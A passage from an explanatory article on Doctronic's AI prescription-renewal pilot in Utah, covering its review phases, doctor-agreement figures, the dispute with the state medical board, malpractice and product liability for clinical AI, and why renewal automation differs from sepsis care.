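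The pilot has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, according to Healthesystems, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases. In both accounts, the software issues renewals in the second phase before any doctor has seen them.

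In the latest detailed account, published seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the software's decisions. There is no public evidence that renewals now run without review.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, if the software acted without waiting for a doctor, it would renew 720 prescriptions for every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would have approved.

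The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

The software referred 28% of renewal requests to a doctor instead of renewing them, and the doctor thought the referral unnecessary in 31% of those cases. Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more requests, which would reduce needless referrals but could increase wrong renewals.

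About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter that Fierce Healthcare dates to April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. State officials replied that they thoroughly vet each company's safety plan, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board. The pilot continued, and in October 2026 it moved towards first prescriptions, for acne, with doctors reviewing every case.

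The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, has warned that AI used without doctors' input puts patients at risk. A visit to renew a prescription can also uncover problems that the patient did not mention in the request. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, notes in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who skip the visit may miss preventive care.

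Supporters compare the software with what patients get now, which may be no renewal at all. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. These are the company's figures, and removing one obstacle would not prevent all the deaths linked to it. But doctor shortages and the cost of visits are real barriers, and Mello argues that the pilot therefore deserves serious analysis.

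The two sides are partly arguing about separate questions. One is whether the board was wrongly left out and the other is whether the software is safe, and answering one would not settle the other. The planned phases would help answer the safety question, provided someone independent of Doctronic checks the renewals.

### Who is liable when it goes wrong

Courts have decided few cases about AI advice in medicine, so predictions about liability rest mostly on older rules. The standard in American malpractice law is whether a clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the software determines by itself whether she was negligent. The table gives the likely legal position in three situations where a patient is harmed.

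| Situation | Clinician | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overrides correct advice | Liable if a competent colleague would have acted on it | Liable for its employees, and perhaps for an alert system that staff could not keep up with | Probably not liable, because the product worked |
| She follows wrong advice | Liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the mistake | Liable for its employees, and perhaps for choosing or installing the software carelessly | Perhaps liable for a defect or a missing warning, but can argue that the doctor made the decision |
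| Nobody asked her | Probably not liable, unless she had a duty to watch or had approved the rule | Exposed, because it chose to let the software act | Exposed if the software failed in its intended use, less so if the hospital went beyond that use |

In a 2021 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how jurors might judge such cases. Participants judged a doctor more favourably if she accepted AI advice to give standard care than if she rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of her.

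Antibiotics are standard care when sepsis is probable. A doctor who refuses an automated order for them and turns out to be wrong has a dead or injured patient and a record of the warning she dismissed. If she approves an unnecessary antibiotic, the harm is usually smaller and harder to trace to her. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore lead her to approve orders she doubts, which would weaken the protection her review is meant to provide.

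A human on the loop may be in the worst position. Suppose software orders two litres of fluid at 3 a.m., with 15 minutes for the doctor on call to object, and she spends those minutes resuscitating another patient. She has the formal power to stop the order but no realistic chance to use it. A hospital that relies on a doctor's veto should specify in advance that the hospital, and not the doctor, is responsible for orders the doctor could not have reviewed in time.

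Makers can also try to limit their liability by contract. Mello points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, whereas Digital Diagnostics accepts it. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and must accept it. Making developers liable would also give them a financial reason to fix errors.

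The argument is weaker when a hospital changes the system. Hospitals often choose the alert threshold for sepsis software. If a hospital also connects a warning to an antibiotic order, a use the maker never intended, it should expect to bear most of the responsibility. FDA clearance would not necessarily protect the maker, because American courts generally allow patients to sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

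A revised EU directive on product liability will give patients a clearer claim against makers of clinical AI, because it expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Courts may presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove, but the patient must still show that a defect was at least likely. A sepsis program that misses one case in five is not obviously defective if its maker advertised that miss rate.

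### Why a renewal is a poor guide to sepsis

When Doctronic's software receives a renewal request, a licensed prescriber has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug. The patient can usually say how they are and whether anything has changed. A pharmacist sees the renewal before the patient gets the tablets and can refer it to a doctor. In suspected sepsis, by contrast, the diagnosis is the main uncertainty, and the patient may be too confused to answer questions.

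The harm from waiting differs even more. Doctronic's software can pass every doubtful request to a doctor, and it passed on more than a quarter of all requests. Someone with a week's supply of medication left loses little by waiting a day, so the benefit lost per hour of delay in the act-or-wait formula is close to zero. Sepsis software could also pass doubtful cases to a doctor, but that would bring back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

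Retinal screening differs from sepsis care in similar ways. The program examines the part of the body where the disease occurs, specialists can check its accuracy by grading the same photographs, and the program makes referrals without having to treat anyone.

Success in Utah would show that a state can supervise software that makes some prescribing decisions and reduce doctors' review in stages. It would provide almost no evidence about whether software can distinguish sepsis from heart failure or bleeding. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs from the pilot for safety, but patients with sepsis usually receive their first antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors through a vein.
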